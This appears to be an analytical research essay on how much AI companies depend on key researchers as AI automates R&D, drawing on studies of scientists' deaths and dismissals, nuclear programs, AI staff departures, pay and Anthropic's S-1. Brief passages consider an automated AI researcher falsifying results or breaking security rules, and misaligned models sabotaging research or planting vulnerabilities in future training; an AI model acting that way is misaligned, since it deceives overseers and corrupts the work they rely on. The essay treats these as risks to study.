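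### What researchers expected in 2025

AI researchers had predicted much of this pattern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Seventeen expected AI systems to become very good at programming first and then gradually do research more independently.

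Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI would generate ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but machine learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience, the student said, find it hard to recognize the valuable ones.

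The interviews suggested three stages. At first, AI speeds up everybody's work but people have to oversee it closely. Next, AI handles parts of a project alone while people still set the high-level direction. Finally, AI runs whole research cycles. Anthropic's reports from 2026 mostly fit the second stage.

One professor expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once they became the bottleneck. In the example with 10 hours of direction-setting and 90 hours of execution, halving the time spent on direction would shorten the research cycle by 5% before automation. After AI cuts execution to 9 hours, the same change shortens it by 26%. The more a program depends on a few people's decisions, the more it gains from automating those decisions, so high dependence gives a company a strong reason to try, though it may not succeed.

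These are only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, and the sample wasn't random. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The companies' employees know more about the latest systems, but they also have financial reasons to be optimistic, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. Still, the 2026 figures now seem to confirm the employees' predictions, which they made before those figures existed.

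### An outside assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. These figures are from the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would lose twice as much research to the same percentage slowdown, but its schedule would slip by no more time than before.

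In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People were still making those contributions, or at least helping to make them, months after Claude began leading a quarter of the research.

METR also found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. A few people's judgment could still be becoming the limit, because a program can accelerate and become more dependent on someone at the same time, as the one in the Amdahl example did.

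METR's analysis of the bottlenecks might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic redacted it. McCandlish said explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help other companies go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR examined how much of the research has to wait for particular people.

### Counting the people who decide

Nearly all the other evidence depends on what companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. The measures also differ. Anthropic reports automation levels for its research as a whole, while OpenAI reports its agents' workdays and their success rates on different categories of task. Nobody can tell from these figures which company relies more on its people.

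Two companies could both report that AI leads 26% of the work and writes 90% of the code, yet depend on their key researchers to very different degrees. One might have 200 people who each choose problems for a small team of agents, while the other has five people who choose all the problems. Losing two of the people who choose problems would seriously harm only the second company.

Some of the measures Chan and colleagues propose would help tell these companies apart, including the number of researchers and how they spend their time. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding which capabilities to develop. Their concern is weaker oversight, but the company would also depend more on each of those people. Headcount alone wouldn't reveal this concentration of control, because a company could keep hundreds of researchers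 while only a few had any say in its direction.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how much experiment compute agents can allocate without human approval. This would be a more direct measure of who sets direction than the share of code or working hours, since a program's experiments show what it has chosen to pursue. They also suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals from agents into important decisions and counting how many of them people reject. If a company kept the results for each person, it could compare a research lead with the deputy likely to succeed her. If the lead rejected 60% of the flawed proposals and the deputy rejected 40%, the company would have a rough idea of how much worse it might be at avoiding bad projects without her.

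None of this would directly show how much a key researcher's departure would set back research. A company could estimate that by comparing a team's progress while its research lead was on leave for several months with the progress of similar teams whose leads were at work. It would have to account for any planning the lead did beforehand and any advice she gave while away. Anthropic has already used its internal messages to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and it could use the same messages to identify which decisions waited for the lead's return.

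## What happened when scientific programs lost leading researchers

An ordinary resignation is poor evidence of how much a researcher mattered, because people often leave projects that are already in trouble. If progress then slows, the trouble may have caused both the slowdown and the departure. Economists have avoided this problem by studying scientists who died early or lost their posts for political reasons. None of these scientists worked on AI, but their cases show how much research depended on individuals before anyone could automate it.

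### Collaborators of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading US life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, when they were 67 or younger and still active in research. They came from a list of about 10,000 scientists, roughly 5% of the profession, with exceptional funding, citations, patents or honors.

The economists followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written at least one paper with one of the 112 stars who died. They matched 96% of these coauthors with someone of similar career age and publication record who had worked with a star who did not die. They gave more weight to papers in more frequently cited journals.

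After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Part of the decline came from papers they would have written with the star, but their output with other people also fell, by about 5%. The decline became statistically significant only after three or four years, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. As a check, they assigned random dates of death to the stars in the comparison group and found no effect.

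The average star had 47 of these coauthors, so a 5% loss for each added up to about the output of 2.5 average coauthors, on top of the loss of the star's own papers. A company that judged a researcher only by her own results would miss the value she adds through her coauthors' work.

The coauthors might have lost the star's skills, connections or ideas. If skills were the main loss, the coauthors who had worked with the star the most should have suffered the most. The table shows the estimates for three groups.

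| Papers written with the star | Change in all output | Change in output without the star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −7.3% | −5.5% |
| 3 to 9 | −11.3% | −7.4% |
| 10 or more | −9.7% | +6.2% |

The differences between the groups are too uncertain to support a conclusion. If anything, the closest collaborators replaced some of the lost joint work by writing more with other people. The stars' connections don't explain the decline well either, since coauthors of stars with ties to funding panels saw no larger a decline than other coauthors. Working at the same institution as the star also made no difference.

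Coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost more than the others. Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars lost about 11%, compared with 3% for coauthors of the rest, although that difference is only marginally significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas, though they call their case circumstantial.

This supports the view that judgment will limit AI progress. AI agents that only ran experiments would have supplied skills that the collaborators could already partly replace. To make up for the rest of the loss, the agents would have needed ideas as good as the star's.

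An AI company could respond to such a loss faster than these scientists did, though, because it can put a deputy in charge and reassign the team. Many of the coauthors ran independent laboratories, and nobody could move staff and money between them when a star died. But the study left out the students and junior researchers in the star's own laboratory, who may have depended on the star most.

The length of the decline matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, a departure that slowed a program by 20% for six months set it back 1.2 months. A permanent 5% slowdown would set it back as much after two years, and the loss would keep growing. But these coauthors' losses took three or four years to become clear, and an AI system could match the lost researcher sooner, so an AI program might never experience most of such a decline.

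The delay may be shorter at an AI company that automates its research. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because coauthors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while and because a typical government grant lasted three to five years. AI companies don't rely on those grants, and faster research would use up the ideas sooner. A program moving five times as fast could get through three and a half years' worth of ideas in about eight months.

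### Outsiders who entered the field

A field can recover from losing a leading researcher even if that researcher's collaborators don't. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. About half died after a long illness, so their colleagues had some time to prepare, and 41% died suddenly.

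To define the fields, the economists took the papers that each star had led in the last five years of life. They used software from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other papers on the same topic, and treated each resulting group as a small subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive, matching the stars by age and the original papers by citations and number of authors. They excluded the stars' own papers so that a subfield wouldn't shrink just because its star had stopped publishing.

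The star's collaborators published less in the subfield after the death, but other people published more. The increase was larger than the decrease, so the subfields that lost a star grew relative to the comparison group. An early version of the study, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so their output would have had to fall by about 65% to cancel that increase.

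The growth was only relative. In the raw averages, activity in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but more slowly where the star had died. The data run to 2006, at least three years after every death.

Most of the newcomers came from other fields and weren't the star's established competitors. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's former collaborators controlled access to funding or journals, or formed a particularly close group.

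A program that loses a leading researcher may not benefit even if the field does. Suppose the leading expert on sparse attention leaves one AI company, and people at two others then take up the problem with new methods. The science may advance faster while her former employer falls further behind.

A company could benefit from losing a research lead if her judgment had become poor or she had been blocking good ideas. A lead who allocates compute for experiments can block a colleague's project more easily than a professor can keep newcomers out of a field. After she leaves, the company can test some of the ideas she rejected, and any that work will partly make up for losing her.

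The newcomers were useful partly because they knew different things. AI researchers copied from one model all have the same knowledge, so they seem less likely to bring this kind of renewal. If a company replaced a research lead with a model trained on her past decisions, it might preserve her mistakes along with her judgment.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the loss of people with the loss of facilities. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others it considered politically unacceptable, and during the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Neither kind of loss was a response to the quality of a department's research. Waldinger could compare departments because the losses varied widely between them.

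Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varied) in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not persist. Dismissing star scientists reduced output far more than dismissing others.

If output followed a bell curve, a department at the 50th percentile would fall to about the 42nd after losing 10% of its scientists, but only to the 48th after losing 10% of its buildings.

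The effect of losing people was four times as large, which can be put into a formula like the earlier one for labor and compute:

output = people^0.8 × facilities^0.2

Losing 10% of the people then reduces output by about 8%. Losing 10% of the facilities reduces it by about 2%, and losing half of them reduces it by 13%. In the earlier formula, which gave labor and compute equal weight, halving compute before automation cut output by 29%.

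The earlier formula probably describes an AI program better than this one does. A mathematician in the 1930s could work in a borrowed room, but training a large model takes a great many chips. Waldinger's four-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to how an AI company should divide its spending between people and computing power.

The difference in recovery is more likely to carry over. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that laboratories can readily buy generic equipment, and they cite the recovery of the universities Waldinger studied as an example. A company can't replace a leading scientist that easily. A department that loses its best people may also find it harder to attract good successors, which would help explain why the damage lasted.

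Computing power falls between these cases. Chips are standard products, but a company that lost a large data center might wait a long time for a replacement if every rival wanted the same chips. Model weights are easier to protect from destruction because a company can keep copies in several places.

The dismissals also removed many people at once. A department that lost several professors lost some of the colleagues who could have taken over their work or trained successors. When one person resigns from a large AI company, most of the people who could do this remain, so Waldinger's results are a better guide to losing a whole research group than to losing one person.

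### Nuclear programs that lost scientists

In some ways, nuclear weapons programs resemble AI programs more than university departments do. They are large, secret and directed toward a goal, and rival states care how fast they move. But governments choose which nuclear scientists to target and often act against the same program in other ways, so there is no natural comparison group.

In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programs. Since 1950, most of the cases have involved the Egyptian, Iraqi and Iranian programs.

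Jordan and Whitlark conclude that losing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and may even strengthen a government's resolve to build the weapon. They don't estimate how long the delays lasted or how long it took to replace the scientists. NDISC's *Targeting the Talent* describes a talk at Notre Dame in which Whitlark counted 48 killings, which she called a small number if the strategy worked and a large one if it didn't.

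The earliest cases don't show that losing scientists can stop a program. Allied forces captured German physicists near the end of the Second World War, but the United States had already learned in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, according to Houghton's dissertation on American scientific intelligence. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, blames the German program's lack of progress on bureaucratic and scientific failings. A book review in War on the Rocks says the American mission that captured the physicists came to focus on keeping German expertise from the Soviet Union.

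Iran's program was much further along. Attacks killed ten of its scientists between 2007 and early 2025, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the program's architect, in 2020. Yet by 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to just short of weapons grade and planning further expansion. The losses hadn't stopped enrichment, but the program might have moved faster without them. They may also have done more harm to work on the weapon itself, which probably depends on fewer specialists than enrichment does.

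Tobey (2012) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that targeting scientists had modest benefits at best and could delay a program but not stop it. Jordan and Whitlark add that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran.

The June 2025 war is the strongest case for a larger effect. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, counts almost 20 scientists killed and argues that their deaths deprived the weapons program of expertise. Some had been potential successors to Fakhrizadeh. Losing a leader and the people ready to take over should do more damage than losing the leader alone. An AI company faces a milder version of this problem when a departing research lead takes several deputies along. However, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities at the same time, so even if the program fell years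 behind, it would be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing people.

Nuclear weapons programs may have depended less on individual judgment than AI programs do. Since 1945, every government that wanted a nuclear weapon has known that one could be built, and much of the work has been engineering toward a known result. A company at the frontier of AI doesn't know which method will produce its next large improvement. Losing the person best at guessing which one will could therefore set it back more than an engineer's death sets back a nuclear program.

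Rehman, who wants governments to consider protecting leading AI researchers, argues that a few people have always driven a disproportionate share of technological change. He cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled in 1955 and who later founded China's ballistic missile program. By then the United States had brought in more than 1,600 German specialists, some of whom played leading roles in its own rocket program. The same person can be far more important to a program with few experts than to one with many. Similarly, a small AI company may depend heavily on someone whom a larger rival could replace from its own staff.

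### Losing a researcher who could have been copied

None of these programs could copy a researcher. If the star scientists Azoulay studied had worked alongside AI systems that were equally good at coming up with ideas, their coauthors could have kept getting new ideas from those systems after the stars died. The historical losses are therefore most relevant to a program whose AI systems are very good at carrying out research but still lack good research judgment.

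Once AI systems can supply both, losing research skill becomes more like losing the buildings in Waldinger's study than losing the scientists. A company could restore the skill by buying chips and loading the saved weights. Lasting damage like that caused by the dismissals would be much less likely, although a chip shortage could still cause a severe temporary slowdown.

Copying also creates a risk that these programs didn't face. If a company discovers that its automated researcher has been falsifying results or breaking security rules, it may have to stop every copy at once, whereas a death removes only one person from a department. The closest historical parallel is a mass dismissal. The company would recover quickly only if it had another trustworthy model or enough people who still knew how to do the work.

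## Pay, departures and staff leverage at AI companies

A Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes a scenario in which Google makes copies of two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Jeff Dean. Both have since left Google. Shazeer joined OpenAI in June 2026, and Dean left that August to start a company. AI companies rarely say how much a departure slows them, but their pay and the concessions they make when people threaten to leave give some indirect evidence.

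### The researchers who left Google

Noam Shazeer co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind many modern AI systems. He left Google in 2021 after it decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, and co-founded Character.AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*, Google rehired him in 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, and the Wall Street Journal reported at the time that his return was a key reason for the deal. The deal also brought back several of his colleagues, so he accounted for only part of the price.

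Opinions differ on what Google got for the money it spent rehiring Noam Shazeer. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says people credit him as a key figure in closing the gap between Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and ChatGPT. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says Google had rehired him specifically to improve its reasoning models, which still hadn't caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts could be right, since Gemini might have been further behind without him.

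Three more researchers were leaving for Anthropic at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals*. John Jumper had won a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures. Jonas Adler worked on AI coding, and Alexander Pritzel worked on training AI systems. Adler's departure might matter in an unusual way, because people who build coding agents help automate everyone else's research.

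The Decoder also reports that the departures dragged down Alphabet's stock, but a fall in the share price is a poor measure of what four researchers were worth to Gemini. For a company worth, say, $4 trillion, a 1% fall is $40 billion, about 15 times the Character.AI deal. Investors may have cared less about the loss itself than about signs that insiders doubted Gemini or that Google was badly managed. They were also scrutinizing spending on data centers, and Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026. Comparing Alphabet's shares with those of similar companies on the same days would remove some of these influences, but it couldn't separate the effect of one researcher's departure from another's.

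Shazeer may have left partly over computing power. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that he told one of his teams that Google had cut its allocation in favor of another project, and that he left shortly afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the cut caused his departure, but the cut is striking because Google had spent billions to get him back. A researcher's good judgment about experiments helps a program less when it can run fewer of them. A rival with spare compute can therefore offer a researcher something that a higher salary can't replace.

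Non-compete clauses can delay such moves. UK courts will enforce them if they consider them reasonable, whereas California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't allow them. Some UK staff at Google DeepMind have reportedly had clauses lasting up to a year. These clauses may discourage people from leaving, but when someone does leave, her employer still loses her work immediately, while the rival has to wait for it. If her knowledge of the field went out of date at the 10% a month assumed earlier, and she learned nothing new while she waited, about 30% of it would still be current after a year.

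Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, replied to the news by saying that Google had the deepest research bench of any AI lab. He was in effect claiming that Google could replace researchers quickly, which is plausible given how many experienced ones it had. But more of them left almost at once. According to The Week's *Google* (2026), Dean left in August along with several other leading researchers, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Shazeer and Dean had been two of Gemini's three co-leads.

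Having several leaders protects a program less if they tend to leave together. If each of three co-leads independently had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least two would be about 10%. In practice, they often have the same reasons to leave, which raises that chance. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI, both approaching stock-market listings, could use valuable shares to attract people, and such an offer might also tempt a departing leader's deputies. It also cites a SignalFire analysis that found engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic eleven times as often as they moved the other way. Part of that ratio may reflect the number of engineers at each company.

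### Whether the models got worse

If Google had depended heavily on Shazeer, its models should have fallen behind after he left in June 2026. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon about three months later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi wrote that Argon was still being evaluated in the autumn but was "almost certainly no match" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a guess based on the lack of people loudly saying otherwise. Even if the guess is correct, Shazeer's departure may not explain the gap, because Google's reasoning models were already behind while he was there.

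Three months is also too soon to judge. A flagship model usually takes longer than that to develop, so Shazeer and his colleagues probably influenced much of Argon before they left. As with the deaths of star scientists, the effect of losing his judgment may be delayed, perhaps until the next generation of models. By then it will be hard to separate the effects of Shazeer's absence from those of Dean's absence, the change in Hassabis's job, and what The Week's contributors describe as a greater focus on making money from AI.

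Elon Musk's company xAI lost a larger share of its original team. Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven other people, at least six of whom had left by February 2026. Two of the six had already gone when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but the model still ranked among the strongest of its time. So a program can lose some of its founders and still reach the frontier. But xAI had become part of SpaceX by the time the last of the six left, and it was also building very large data centers, which could have hidden the effect of losing people.

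In 2025 Meta recruited many well-known researchers within a few months, reorganized its AI work around them, and spent heavily on computing power. If its models later rose in the rankings, the new researchers, the reorganization or the computing power could explain it. Even if the hiring was responsible, the rankings wouldn't show which of the new researchers mattered.

### What high pay measures

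The most famous of Meta's reported offers was $250 million over four years for one researcher, or $62.5 million a year. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites it as an example of how lavishly technology companies spend on top talent. Around the beginning of 2025, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* put packages for standout AI researchers at $5 million a year or more.

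This researcher's pay is better evidence of how much Meta valued their work in absolute terms than of how much it thought the program would slow down without them. $62.5 million is about 0.03% of the $205 billion that Google planned to spend in 2026. A company with a budget that large could justify the pay if the researcher made its spending just 0.03% more productive.

A researcher's pay can rise even as her percentage contribution to a program's productivity falls. Suppose she makes a program with a $10 billion annual budget 1% more productive, which is worth $100 million a year. The program then automates much of its work and its budget grows to $50 billion, while her contribution shrinks to 0.5%. That contribution is now worth $250 million a year, although losing her would slow the program by only half as much. Someone who saw only that her salary had risen might think the program had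 become more dependent on her.

The timing also weakens the claim that automation caused the high pay by making judgment scarce. Google paid $2.7 billion for Character.AI's people and technology in 2024, and Meta made its offers in 2025. As late as February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. Companies may have expected that a few people would eventually direct thousands of agents, or they may have been responding to an existing shortage of skilled researchers. An AI expert told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The venture capitalist thought the number had since grown, but that very few people could advance the state of the art.

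Companies might also pay for knowledge of a rival's methods. If so, the highest offers should go to people who have just left a leading company, and offers should fall quickly the longer they have been away. The $250 million offer doesn't fit this explanation especially well, because the researcher had co-founded a startup that trained AI agents to use computers. Shazeer fits it better because he co-led Gemini until he left, but OpenAI had other reasons to want him. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's earliest days. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that Shazeer's new job is research into methods of building models, which seems to require good judgment more than knowledge of Google's recent methods.

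Some of the money may pay for publicity. A famous recruit can reassure investors and help attract other hires, even if her own research is ordinary. This would explain why a company might outbid everyone else for a researcher whom her colleagues consider good but replaceable. Pay also has to make up for a job's drawbacks. Schneier cites studies in which researchers accepted salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that allowed them to publish than for comparable jobs that prohibited it. Frontier AI companies keep much of their work secret, which probably raises pay for many of their researchers, but a difference of that size can't explain offers of tens of millions.

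Schneier thinks companies are making a mistake, because teams rather than individuals do the most important scientific work. The essay cites research showing that papers by larger teams have more impact, and that Nobel laureates publish with increasingly large teams. But a large team can still depend on one person. If 50 people spend two years testing an idea that one of them had, all 50 will be listed as authors, but without her they might have spent those years on something worse. Schneier's advice to build strong institutions is more convincing. A laboratory where several people can choose and stop projects should lose less when one of them leaves, whatever it pays them.

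A researcher's pay might not show how much a program depends on her, even if it accurately reflects her market price. To keep her, her employer has to match the best offer from a rival, which depends on what she is worth to the rival. If a rival would pay $50 million for her and her employer would lose $500 million without her, she may settle for a little over $50 million, which would greatly understate the program's dependence on her. Her pay would overstate that dependence if the rival mainly wanted to learn her employer's secrets and her employer had three deputies who could do her work.

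### Anthropic's registration statement

Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it has to file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business and risks. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI submitted one confidentially in June 2026. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* (2026), Altman has suggested that the company probably won't list before 2027. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

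Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, and KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counts failure to retain key staff among the mundane ones. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic also calls competition for qualified employees exceptionally intense and says it has escalated significantly. These warnings are weak evidence of dependence on key staff, because companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that might hurt investors and almost any technology company could say the same about its staff.

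Anthropic's disclosures to investors about its models are less routine. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. Misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that such flaws could be hard to detect or fix. Anthropic is therefore warning investors that it depends on both its people and its models, but it doesn't say which loss would hurt more. On thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. For now, people are needed to carry out the plan.

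Anthropic's hiring supports this. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). During the same period, Claude went from writing very little of the company's code to writing most of it. Free Press Journal reports more than 600 open roles, with base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers. The company evidently still wants engineers despite this automation, although its revenue also grew enormously and many of the new employees presumably don't do research. In Fourie's model, a laboratory also hires more people at first as execution gets cheaper.

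Anthropic's stock market listing could change how easily it keeps people. At the end of June, its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and $50.1 billion of that had already vested. The unvested $48.1 billion gave people a reason to stay. But employees who can sell their shares no longer need a salary. On the company's first day of trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly worried about keeping people who are committed to the company's mission.

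The easing of restrictions on selling Anthropic shares may eventually provide better evidence than ordinary resignations do of how much research teams depend on their leaders. Eligible holders can transfer up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading and a further 35% after Anthropic releases its 2026 results. Those dates don't depend on whether a particular research project is in trouble. If some teams lose their leaders soon after the restrictions end and similar teams don't, Anthropic could compare their progress. People on failing projects might still be the most likely to leave, so the comparison would work best if it used how much stock each leader could sell, rather than who left.

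### Threats to leave

Employees have leverage over a program that depends on them, because they can threaten to leave unless it changes course. One person's threat may not achieve much. Shazeer could not get Google to release his chatbot in 2021. Google paid a great deal to get him back, but only after he had left, and his position as co-lead of Gemini apparently didn't protect his team's compute.

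Employees have more power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was chief executive again within a week. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the computing power they would need. If they had left, the board would have kept OpenAI's model weights but almost nobody who could develop the next model, and no AI system in 2023 could have done that work.

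The venture capitalist writing for Brookings sees this as one of several signs that AI companies' technical staff have unusual power over their employers, and expects that power to grow. The essay concedes that a single employee may not be able to stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that other people replace those who resign in protest. The OpenAI case was also unusually favorable to the staff, because they wanted to restore a chief executive and a large company was ready to hire them. A demand to slow down would cost their employer money, and rivals would have less reason to support it.

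Employees signed a letter about the pace of AI development in July 2026. By October, thezvi had interpreted Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This doesn't show whether the letter had any influence, since Anthropic might have promised less without it. A letter generally puts little pressure on a company unless the company believes the signers would stop working.

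### Who gains leverage from automation

The earlier square-root formula gives a rough idea of how automation changes these threats. Suppose that five of a program's 100 researchers set its direction, and that it later adds agents that do as much work as 900 researchers. The table shows how much output the program initially loses, depending on who walks out.

| Who leaves | Before automation | With agents that need no direction | With agents that only the five can direct |
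|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of the other 95 researchers | 68% | 5% | 5% |
| The five who set direction | 3% | 0.3% | 69% |

Before automation, a walkout by most of the staff would be a disaster, as it would have been for OpenAI in 2023. With 900 researchers' worth of agents, the same walkout would reduce the program's output by only about 5%. Most employees would lose their leverage whether or not the agents needed direction. But if only five people could direct the agents, those five could do as much damage by leaving as 90 of their colleagues could have done before automation. The 3% in the second row is probably too low because it treats the five as ordinary researchers, but the contrast would remain even if they were several times as productive.

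The five would keep that power only until somebody else learned to direct the agents. A company with many capable deputies could promote replacements within weeks. A company that had laid off most of its other researchers would have fewer candidates, so cutting junior staff to save money could give the remaining senior people more leverage.

A small group might also use its leverage differently from a large one, because a company can satisfy five people privately with money, compute or a promotion much more easily than it can satisfy 700. If those five cared mainly about safety, they could insist on it, but if they didn't, the other employees would have little power to object. Dependence on a few people is therefore a poor substitute for dependence on many if the aim is for staff to restrain their employer.

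Voting rights could preserve some influence for employees whose work the company no longer needs. Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single share. Other employees will get a class of shares with votes on a few special matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so automating their jobs wouldn't by itself take those votes away. But the employees' voting shares expire when the founders' share does, and the trust takes over once enough founders have left.

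## What a rival gains from people, weights and computing power

Losing a researcher slows a program by about the same amount whether she retires or joins a rival, but if she joins a rival, the rival also speeds up. In the earlier example of a program moving at five times its old pace, a departure left it six months of progress behind an equally fast rival. If that rival had hired the researcher and become 10% faster, the gap would have been nine months.

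The 10% is hypothetical, because companies don't publish how much a new researcher added to their progress. The rival's gain could also be much larger or smaller than the first program's loss. A rival that already has several people like her gains little, while one that has nobody like her may gain a lot, as China did from Qian Xuesen.

A rival might instead steal a program's model weights, or war or sabotage might disable the program's data centers. The table compares the four events.

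| Event | Does it slow the program? | Does it speed up the rival? | How long recovery takes | How automation changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival hires a researcher | Yes | Yes, if it can use her skills | Until a successor or an AI system matches her | Both effects may grow while AI systems lack her judgment, then shrink |
| A researcher dies or leaves the field | Yes, by about as much | No, but it gains relative to the program | The same | The loss may grow at first, then shrink |
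| A rival steals the weights | Not directly | Yes, if it has the chips to run them | The program still has the model, but needs a better one to regain its lead | The rival's gain grows, because the weights can now do research |
| Computing power goes out of service | Yes | No, but it gains relative to the program | Months for a damaged site, perhaps years for lost chip factories | The loss grows, because agents need chips as well |

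### Weights without chips

A hired researcher can work for only one program at a time, but after a theft both programs have the model. The owner loses some of its lead but can otherwise carry on as before, unless it responds with security measures that slow down its own staff.

How much the thief gains depends on how many copies of the stolen model it can run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine a program running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They think that even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A thief with a hundredth of the chips could run only 100 copies. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

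The earlier example with labor and compute gives a rough idea of the difference. Agents that did the work of 900 researchers made a program of 100 people about 3.2 times as productive. A rival with 100 researchers and as many chips would gain just as much from a stolen copy of the model. With a tenth of the chips, it could run agents that did the work of only 90 researchers, and its output would rise by 38%. Before automation, a stolen model might have been a useful product, but it would not have added much research labor.

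A stolen copy also goes out of date. In TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has recently doubled about every three months. If that trend continues, a copy would have a quarter of the newest model's multiplier after six months. The thief could use the copy to improve its own models in the meantime, but the weights don't include the methods used to produce them or the records of failed experiments. Someone who had worked on the model might know both, so stolen weights and a hired researcher could be worth more together than separately.

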